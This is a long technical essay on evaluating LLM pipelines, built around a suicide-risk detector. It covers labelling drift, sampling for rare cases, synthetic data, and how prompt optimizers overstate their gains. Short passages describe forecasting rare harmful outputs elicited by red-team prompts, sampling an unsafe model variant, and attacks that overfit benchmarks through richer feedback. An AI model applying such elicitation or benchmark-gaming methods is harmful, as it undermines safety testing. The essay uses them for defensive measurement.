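Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for the way the nine practitioners in their study kept revising their standards as they graded outputs. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, so those labels did not record what the participant thought.

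Drift halfway through a set does measurable damage. Suppose the clinicians add their rule on wishes to be dead after labelling 100 of the 200 conversations, and each half contains four such wishes. The first four are labelled negative and the last four positive. A pipeline that flags all eight raises four false alarms, and one that flags none of them has four misses, which lowers its recall by about 10 points. No consistent pipeline can match all eight labels. The only fix is to relabel the first half under the new rule.

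Some drift is an improvement, because the clinicians have noticed something the guide overlooked. But the standard can also shift towards whatever the system produces. Two participants relaxed "all entities must be proper nouns" to "most" after seeing that the outputs often fell short. Shankar and colleagues describe this as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour. The change may have been a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, but routinely relaxing criteria in this way would let a weak pipeline pass.

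This risk is smaller for the detector than for a system that writes text, because the detector's labels describe the user and clinicians can assign them without seeing any output. The risk returns when clinicians review conversations the pipeline missed. After reading 30 of these, a clinician may begin to see the thirty-first as harmless, so the reason for any change to the guide should refer only to the conversation.

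Shankar and colleagues recommended that tools let people refine criteria while they grade outputs. But the team eventually has to stop revising the criteria for a set that will support a gate. Mei and colleagues tested their list of questions in four rounds of five papers each, revised it after every round, and finalized it before the main annotation. The detector team could do the same with a few batches of conversations that it doesn't need for the held-out set, then freeze the guide while the clinicians label the rest.

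Even then, the standard may change. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the pipeline, including a new underlying model, can produce outputs that prompt people to rethink their criteria. When that happens, the team should finish the current comparison under the old version of the guide and revise the guide afterwards. Otherwise it can't tell whether the new pipeline is better or only suits the new standard.

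## Whether the examples cover what the system will meet

Even perfect labels give a misleading score if they are on the wrong inputs. "Coverage" can mean that a set matches the mix of real inputs, so that its average score estimates the average in live use, or that it includes every kind of input that matters, so that rare failures show up. With a fixed number of labels, these two goals conflict, because using more labels on rare kinds of input makes the mix less realistic.

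A random sample roughly matches the overall mix of traffic but may contain few or no rare cases. If 1% of traffic is of a particular kind, a random sample of 200 will contain two examples of it on average, and none about 13% of the time (0.99^200).

Finding no failures is also weak evidence that there are none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the usual "rule of three". If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. A system with no failures in 300 randomly sampled conversations could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

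That limit can be less reassuring than it sounds. In *Beyond Simulations*, written mostly by employees of the company that makes Ash, clinicians read 600 random conversations. They found suicide or self-harm risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, Ash fails to respond to risk in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations contained risk, so a system that missed half of those would still be within the limit. The six cases alone put recall between 54% and 100%.

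### Oversampling and reweighting

Stratified sampling lets a team study rare cases closely and still estimate live performance. The team divides traffic into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of live traffic.

The detector's held-out set is 20% positive, but live traffic in the running example is 1% positive. To match live traffic, each positive gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and each negative 0.99/0.80 = 1.24. The pipeline flags 92.5% of positives and 5% of negatives, so it would flag 0.01 × 92.5% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.9% of live conversations. Without the weights, the team would expect 22.5%, the share it flagged in the held-out set. Weighting barely changes accuracy, from 94.5% to 95.0%.

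These weights can't correct the recall figure if the 40 positives are unlike the positives in live traffic. To find representative ones, the team needs strata that it can define before anyone has labelled anything. It could run a cheap model over 100,000 live conversations, sort them by risk score, and have clinicians label 100 from each band:

| Risk score | Live conversations | Positives in 100 labelled | Caught by the pipeline | Live conversations per label |
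|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 60 | 57 | 10 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 4 | 3 | 90 |
| Low | 90,000 | 0 | – | 900 |

The pipeline caught 60 of the 64 positives, or 94%. But each positive in the medium band represents 90 live conversations, and each in the high band only 10. Weighted accordingly, the pipeline caught an estimated 840 of 960, or 87.5%, which is below the 90% bar.

That estimate is fragile, since catching the fourth positive in the medium band would have raised it to 97%. The low band is a bigger problem because, by the rule of three, up to 3% of it could be positive. That is 2,700 conversations, nearly three times the estimated number of positives in the other two bands. To lower that limit to 90, clinicians would have to read 3,000 low-scoring conversations without finding a positive, which would take 250 hours. Looking for a better screening model first would be less work.

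A good screening score reduces the number of examples that need labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a model that finds paragraphs about wages, which are a small minority of its documents. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata cut the variance of the recall estimate by almost two thirds compared with random sampling. Importance sampling, a more general method, gives each example its own chance of selection and weights it by p(x)/q(x), its frequency in live traffic divided by its frequency in the sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two methods because strata limit the effect of poorly calibrated scores.

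The choice of negatives matters too. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting money laundering, keeps every illicit transaction and samples twice as many legitimate ones. Up to 30% of the legitimate transactions are ones that earlier models scored as suspicious. For the detector, the equivalents of these suspicious-looking negatives are song lyrics, fiction and people who are moving abroad.

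Weighting can also make a large set faster to rerun. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose 519-question test takes three hours. The agent's developers sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and ran one question from each. With 200 questions, their estimate differed from the full score by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 questions chosen at random. However, any cases missing from the full set are also missing from the subset.

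### Real, expert-written and adversarial examples

Only live traffic can show the mix of cases the system will meet, and only if the team samples it at random or records how likely each conversation was to be picked. hamel.dev lists other ways to choose traces, but each misses some problems. Choosing with a classifier favours problems it can already detect, and choosing from complaints leaves out whatever users don't report.

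The best evidence for random samples comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations at a random user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared this with an adversarial test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose rate in live use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the adversarial test did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

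The random sample did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

Adversarial sets are still useful for comparing versions because they contain enough failures to count, but they can exaggerate a gain. In OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations, the pass rates on three hard sets imply that undesired replies fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm, 89% for other mental health conversations, and 94% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The report estimated that the reductions in live traffic were 65%, 65% and 80%, respectively.

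Experts can write cases that fill a particular gap, such as the user who rehomes a cat before moving abroad, but these cases reflect how the experts expect users to talk. One of Ash's users had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which a clinician would be unlikely to invent. When the user later referred only to the symbols, Ash's safety classifier was not triggered.

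### Synthetic examples and where they mislead

A language model can write thousands of examples, but if it is simply asked for test cases, they come out generic and repetitive. hamel.dev recommends that the team first list the ways in which inputs differ, write roughly 20 combinations by hand, and have a model propose more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into an input. For the detector, one combination might be "high risk, indirect signs, Spanish, talking about himself".

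A grid of user traits makes gaps in coverage easy to see. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test with ten simulated users, each with one of four risk levels and one of three degrees of openness. That makes 12 combinations, so at least two have no user.

Synthetic conversations written to fill a coverage grid may not resemble real ones. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic conversations with transcripts of real online counselling. The synthetic conversations overstated clinical signs such as severe depression, included fewer biographical details, and had smaller emotional swings. The comparison is imperfect because people may talk to a counsellor differently from how they talk to a chatbot. But if synthetic users state their symptoms more plainly than real users do, a detector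 tested on them will seem better than it is.

Simulated users are also too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information up front than the people did and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a fairness check that relied on simulators would be least reliable for the groups it most needed to cover.

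Synthetic questions can still support some comparisons between systems. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that answer questions from documents. Different retrieval settings ranked in much the same order on synthetic questions as on real ones, but the best language model often differed. The systems scored lower on the real questions, which tended to be vaguer. The study ranked only four or five systems at a time, so the pattern is tentative.

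*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found similarly inflated scores and a bias towards systems built on the model that wrote the questions. The quality of the generator also matters. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), accuracy on synthetic questions correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on human-written ones, but at only 0.28 when the small model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the synthetic questions.

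Teams can check synthetic text for realism. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle high-risk conversations, compared its simulated patients' messages with 50 real conversations. Such a check can show that typical messages sound right, but 50 conversations contain few unusual messages. For the detector, synthetic conversations belong in the feedback set and in tests for specific bugs, not among the 180 positives used to determine whether recall is above 90%.

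### Ways of measuring coverage

The best-known method predates ChatGPT. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a table with abilities as rows and three types of test as columns. The first type is a simple case with a known answer. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, and the third makes one that should affect it in a known direction. For the detector, two rows might look like this:

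| Ability | Simple case | Change that should not matter | Change that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Had suicidal thoughts ten years ago and is well now: no flag | Name a different town | Move the thoughts to this week: flag |
| Who is at risk | Wants to help a friend who is at risk: no flag | Rename the friend | Make it the user who is at risk: flag |

The second type needs no labels, so the team can run it on any amount of live traffic. In one study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

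hamel.dev advises against building a large table of every kind of query the team can imagine. The detector's team has more reason than most to fill one in, because its misses are so rare. An approach between the two is to add tests while revising the prompt. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), 52% of the examples that people collected this way exposed a failure, compared with 27% in the ordinary workflow.

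Some newer methods measure coverage numerically. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating questions to test document search, measures how evenly a set covers different types of user. Its own sets are nearly even, and sets written by people are much less so. However, the method chose the user types itself, and real users are rarely spread evenly, so a high score indicates breadth but not realism. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) also found that a broad selection is not necessarily representative. Across 200 random groups of six benchmarks, the range of abilities a group covered had almost no correlation (0.09) with how well it reproduced the full suite's ranking of models.

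All these measures depend on somebody's list of categories. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) instead takes the list from a language model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of separate concepts, and measures how strongly a benchmark activates each one. A score of 1 is the benchmark's average, and a score near zero means the concept is missing. The detector team could run the same analysis on live traffic to look for concepts that are active there but absent from its set.

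### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict them at Anthropic. A prompt that gets a safe reply on the first try may still get a harmful one on one try in 1,000. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and extrapolate from the prompts where it is highest:

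1. Take between 100 and 1,000 test prompts and measure p for each, either by running it many times or by reading the probability of a particular output from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected p for the worst of n prompts in live use.

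Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts the probability p of a harmful reply at 1% for the worst prompt and 0.1% for the tenth worst. Then −ln p is 4.6 for the worst and 6.9 for the tenth worst, so the worst prompt's −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. At 100,000 prompts it is 2.05, so the worst prompt should get a harmful reply about 13% of the time.

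The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues tested it on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An error of a factor of ten is large, but a test with no failures provides even less information.

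Measuring very small probabilities normally takes many samples. If a prompt gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary tries will produce no harmful replies 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can estimate a probability of that size from 500 replies, by sampling from an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful replies more often and then reweighting the results.

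These forecasts assume that live prompts resemble the test prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the estimated chance of a rare failure varied substantially with the type of prompt. The detector team could run each positive many times and forecast the worst miss rate among 10,000 positives. That would help with conversations the pipeline catches only some of the time, but it would not predict a miss on a private code of shapes and colours if the set contained nothing like it.

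### How a set ages and how to refresh it

A set that matched live traffic when the team built it gradually stops matching it. Users change, the company opens the service to new groups, and a new chatbot model changes the conversations that the detector reads. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts based on public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 by a factor of 2.44. The age of the public conversations may explain part of that gap, but they also came from different users, who had agreed to release their chats and received free access.

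If only the mix of users has changed, reweighting the existing examples is enough. Suppose the detector catches 94% of at-risk users who write in English and 80% of those who write in Spanish. When 5% of at-risk users write in Spanish, overall recall is 93.3%. If the company launches in Mexico and that share rises to 40%, recall falls to 88.4%, even though the pipeline and the evaluation set are the same. A new kind of user, such as teenagers, requires new labelled conversations.

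Sets also become too easy. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions chosen so that models available in August 2026 would score between 47% and 75%. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 92%. The set still ranked models well, so a score can lose its original meaning within weeks even when comparisons between systems remain sound.

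hamel.dev suggests running checks that always pass less often, or retiring them. It accepts that scores will stop being comparable as the set changes, and recommends tracking long-term progress with product measures such as how many users leave. That won't work for the detector, because a missed at-risk user may leave no trace in those figures.

Two standard methods from educational testing keep scores comparable when an evaluation set changes. One is to carry some old examples, called anchor items, into the new set. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that holding the difficulty of these items constant puts both sets on the same scale. The other is to run the same systems on both sets. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this when a benchmark changes and says scores from the two versions should otherwise count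 as separate series.

Suppose the incumbent's recall is 92.5% on the old set and 86% on a refreshed one, and a new candidate gets 90% on the refreshed set. The candidate is 4 points better on the same conversations, even though its score is below the incumbent's old 92.5%. The incumbent's drop could mean that live conversations have become harder or that the team chose harder examples this time. If the team weighted each set to match live traffic when it was built, the choice of examples is a much less likely explanation, and the 90% bar still refers to the share of at-risk users that the service catches.

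Replacing a language model that grades outputs also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first running the new judge on a frozen set of anchor examples. If the scores have shifted but the examples rank in the same order, the team can adjust for the shift. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore the old outputs, and if the new judge can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it.

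## How far a search overstates its own gains

The score of the version that wins a search will be too high on average, even if every label in the selection set is right and the examples match live use. This is known as the winner's curse. The candidate with the best of several noisy scores was usually lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to new examples.

Suppose ten candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a team scores each on 50 examples. If their errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's score will average about 8.7 points too high. With 800 examples, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the average overestimate to about 2.2 points.

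Teams normally score all the candidates on the same examples, so the candidates share some of their luck. An easy or hard set shifts all ten scores in the same direction and doesn't affect which candidate wins. The choice depends only on each candidate's own luck, such as a phrase in its prompt that happens to suit three of the 50 conversations. If half of the variance in the scores is shared, the winner's average excess falls from 8.7 points to 6.2. If all ten candidates were right and wrong on the same examples, there would be no winner's curse.

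### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a search that compares several candidates with an incumbent in each round. A candidate's true gain is its accuracy minus the incumbent's over all inputs of the relevant kind, and its measured gain is the same difference on the selection set. The model splits the measured gain into three parts:

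measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error is the same for every candidate in the round, because they all face the same incumbent on the same examples. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those examples, every candidate's gain looks too large. The own error differs from one candidate to the next. The model treats the true gains and both kinds of error as independent draws from bell curves. For the candidate with the highest measured gain, the expected overstatement is then

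(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

where

- s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains
- e is the standard deviation of their own errors
- σ = √(s² + e²) is the standard deviation of the measured gains within one round
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variance in those measured gains that comes from real differences
- κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of candidates (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16)
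- c is the shared error and E[c] is its average, which is zero on a fresh selection set.

The ten candidates in the example are truly equal, so s and h² are zero. With σ at 5.7 points, the formula gives the same 8.7 points.

Real differences between candidates reduce the overstatement, because the winner is then more often the candidate that is truly best. Suppose an optimizer proposes four changes to the risk detector, and their true effects on recall have a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the variance of each change's own error is 0.05 divided by the number of positives, which is within the range implied by Hu and Tang's runs. The winner's gain in recall would then be overstated on average by 5.1 points with 16 positives, 2.8 points with the 40 in the team's selection set, and 0.6 points with 256.

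The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the search keeps it. Most searches keep it only if it appears to beat the incumbent, which increases the overstatement when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a single candidate is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the standard error is also 5 points. The search will keep the candidate about 16% of the time, and in those cases the candidate will appear 2.6 points better on average.

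Many of the rewrites that a search proposes make the prompt worse. Hu and Tang scored every candidate from some exploratory runs on 600 held-out examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

### Selection scores against held-out accuracy

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study and wrote down its hypotheses and tests before the first run. Small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school maths (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four rewrites. The search kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instruction.

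The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 examples and stayed the same throughout a run. The failures came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave the model no extra information to write from. Each combination of model, task and set size ran eight times, and the researchers measured the results on 600 new held-out examples. All figures are in percentage points:

| Task and model | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
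|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 examples, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. The reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also had the clearest false gain, because with 16 examples its selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

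The formula was accurate on average for changes accepted in the first round, before the selection set had been reused. With 16 examples, the observed overstatement was 9.1 points, and the predicted overstatement, adjusted for the search having accepted the change, was 9.0. The formula was much less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77, for instance, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 12.9.

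Later rounds are harder to predict because the search has already used the examples. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and a new candidate has to beat that score. This tends to make E[c] negative, and later accepted changes did overstate their gains by less, an average of 5.2 points with 16 examples. But the errors added up, so with 16 examples the incumbent's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten, after allowing for luck in the starting prompt's score.

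A team with a pipeline already in use usually starts from a competent prompt, which leaves less room for real gains. Hu and Tang tested this case with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, starting from an instruction that an earlier search had produced. With 16 selection examples, the average reported gain from the loops on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the average reported gain was 11.7 points, but the real gain was 0.2.

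### GEPA and MIPROv2

The two prompt optimizers described earlier also choose their final version by its score on a selection set. Hu and Tang ran both in DSPy, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B to propose new prompts. The table gives the average gain over the starting prompt in five runs, on the selection set and on the 600 held-out examples. For the GEPA rows, the search stopped after 1,000 runs of the pipeline.

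| Optimizer and task | 16 selection examples: measured / held-out gain | 256 selection examples: measured / held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

With 16 examples, the gain on TREC measured by GEPA's selection score was twice the real gain. These figures describe the validation score that a developer sees when a search finishes. They are not evidence against GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test sets.

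A larger selection set made the measured gains more accurate on every task, but it improved the final system only on some. With 256 examples instead of 16, the Qwen2.5 loops gained an extra 10.5 and 6.4 held-out points on TREC, and MIPROv2 nearly doubled its gain there. The larger set made little or no difference on GSM8K and Banking77, where the possible gains were small and the candidates differed so little that choosing the wrong one had little effect.

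GEPA did not benefit from a larger selection set, even on TREC. One reason is that 1,000 pipeline runs are enough for only about three candidates with 256 selection examples, whereas 16 examples allow about ten times as many rewrites. But a longer search didn't change the result. After 2,250 runs, the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256, while the overstatement with 16 examples had grown to 26.5 points.

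A search with a small selection set can find a good prompt but greatly overstate its performance. Scoring the final prompt on held-out examples can correct that estimate. But if the search picked an inferior prompt, as MIPROv2 did on TREC with 16 examples, held-out scoring will not recover the better one.

### Gains that disappeared or reversed

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and a second optimizer, SkillOpt, on two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were HotpotQA and competition maths. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions that the model reads before each task, and accepts an edit only if the selection score rises. The selection sets had 50 or 100 examples, while the held-out sets had 500 for HotpotQA and 250 for maths.

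Neither optimizer improved either model on HotpotQA. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits because it raised the selection score by 0.8 points, but the held-out score then fell by 6.2 points. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers in answers, so the model might write "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the gold label was "8,211".

Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce in the DeepSeek runs. They took the differences between the winning version and the original on each selection example, shifted them so that the average gain was zero, and flipped their signs at random. They repeated this for as many simulated candidates as the search had tried and kept the best score. With SkillOpt on maths, the best of 20 simulated candidates with no true gain typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. The gain reported from the real search was 6.0 points,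 but the gain on held-out problems was 0.4. GEPA's 6.0-point gain on maths was larger than the best chance gain in 95% of the simulations, and most of it survived on held-out problems.

GEPA's maths prompts raised held-out accuracy by 5.6 points with DeepSeek and 7.6 with Qwen. The DeepSeek gain came more from readable, correctly formatted final answers than from better maths. Of the 18 problems that changed from wrong to right, 12 previously had no readable final answer and six had the right answer in the wrong format.

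The largest reversal came from SkillOpt with Qwen on HotpotQA, where a gain of 15.6 points on the selection set became a loss of 3.2 on held-out questions. The winner's curse probably isn't the main explanation, because the edited version scored 77.6 on the selection set and slightly higher, 78.9, on held-out questions. The starting version scored only 62.0 on the selection set, while the baseline prompt scored 82.2 on held-out questions. Chance in the choice of 100 questions would hardly ever produce a 20-point gap. The gap may have arisen because the starting version in SkillOpt's search already included a one-line skill document, which the held-out baseline did not. A team should therefore score the original and final versions on the same held-out examples with the same setup.

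Small sets can also fail to separate good changes from bad ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a GEPA-style search to improve the prompts of a panel of three LLM judges that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Two new versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, and the original got 15. On 120 held-out examples, one new version scored 59.2%, the other 50.8% and the original 53.3%. The exact size of the 8.3-point difference between the new versions is uncertain, because repeated runs of the original on 120 examples varied by about 3.3 points. But each example in a set of 24 is worth 4.2 points, so the development set could hardly have shown which version was better.

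### Why large public test sets held up

Older research on reused test sets is much more reassuring. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, scores entries on a public part of the test set while a competition is running and uses the other part once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign that entrants had overfitted to the public part. Even among the best-scoring entries, any overstatement was typically less than one point of accuracy.

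Results on image benchmarks were similar. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores fell when other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

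The obvious explanation for the contrast is that these sets are far larger than the ones prompt optimizers use. The arithmetic of the ten equal candidates can test this, since it also allows for the much larger number of entries. The table gives the average excess of the winner's score in points, if all versions are truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent:

| Examples in the set | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
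|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Comparing 10,000 versions instead of 10 makes the overstatement about 2.5 times as large, but testing on 10,000 examples instead of 200 makes it seven times smaller. A huge competition on a large evaluation set can therefore overstate its winner's accuracy by less than a short prompt search on a small set.

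Hu and Tang found gaps of 1.3 to 4.9 points with 256 examples. If those gaps kept shrinking with the square root of the set size, they would be between 0.2 and 0.8 points with 10,000 examples. This extrapolates over a wide range, but the result agrees well with what Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle.

The Kaggle competitions also provide little evidence about small sets. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps between the two scores. One of the five had not split its test set at random, three had 209 examples or fewer in one of the two parts, and the last had about 4,000 examples but only seven human subjects. Roelofs and colleagues attributed these gaps more to noise and faulty splits than to overfitting, and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. The detector's selection set has 200 examples, and recall is measured on only 40 of them.

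Overstatement depends on more than set size and the number of decisions. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by their test scores. For each model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same combination. The average overstatement was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 model-task pairs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

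Hu and Tang's formula suggests that this is because training settings can make a large real difference to a model, so s is large compared with e and the best combination tends to win on any reasonable set. When models make similar mistakes, e is also small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives this explanation for the image benchmarks. However, an overstatement smaller than run-to-run variation can still be too large for a gate. If a pipeline's recall varies by 4 points from run to run, an overstatement of 3 points would be enough for a pipeline with a true recall of 88% to pass a 90% bar.

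Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer a further explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* for why reuse has done so little harm. They had Claude agents build machine-learning models while repeatedly checking their scores on validation sets, mostly of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Another agent then summarized each strategy in 32 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words), and a fresh agent that had never seen the validation scores could largely reproduce the result from that summary. A summary that short can't contain much information about the quirks of particular examples. Agents also did just as well when told only whether each new model had beaten the previous best.

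Their guarantee for that last setup depends on the size of the set and the number of decisions. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories of feedback. On 5,000 examples, the validation accuracy of the seventh improvement is very likely to be within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. By the same formula, the margin on 200 examples is 23.5 points, which is too wide to help the detector team.

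These reassuring results mostly come from developers who follow a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that reuse is riskier when a submission can be the best in more than one way. They attacked four LLM benchmarks with between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions each. When the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score, the gap between the reused and held-out scores reached an average of 4.1 points in the worst tenth of trials. It reached 8.4 points when the attacker also saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one matched or beat on all tasks. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, this extra feedback raised the share of trials in which the attacker came first on the reused set but not on the held-out one from 1% to 99%.

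In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the examples needed grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development, since their submissions were designed to exploit it. GEPA is at least exposed to it, because it uses the result on every selection example and keeps a candidate even if it is best on just a few of them.

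## Whether stricter rules cure the overstatement

A stricter rule could stop a search from keeping useless or harmful changes, or it could give the team an accurate estimate of the gain after the search. These aims need different remedies because a search can select good changes and still produce an inflated score, as GEPA did on TREC with 16 selection examples.

Attempts at the first aim usually start from greedy acceptance, the common rule of keeping a candidate whenever it outscores the incumbent on the selection set.

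### PACE: a bet on every disagreement

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes replacing greedy acceptance with a test that works like a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same example, and skip it if both are right or both are wrong.
3. On a discordant item, bet half of the current wealth that the candidate is the one that is right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
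4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the examples run out first.

Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5^8 is about 25.6. A single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or worse, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20. This holds however often someone checks the wealth, so the test can stop as soon as it reaches 20.

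In the GEPA step on the risk detector, the new version did better than the old one on five positive examples and worse on one. Its wealth on those examples could not have exceeded 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so PACE would have rejected it, and so would McNemar's test.
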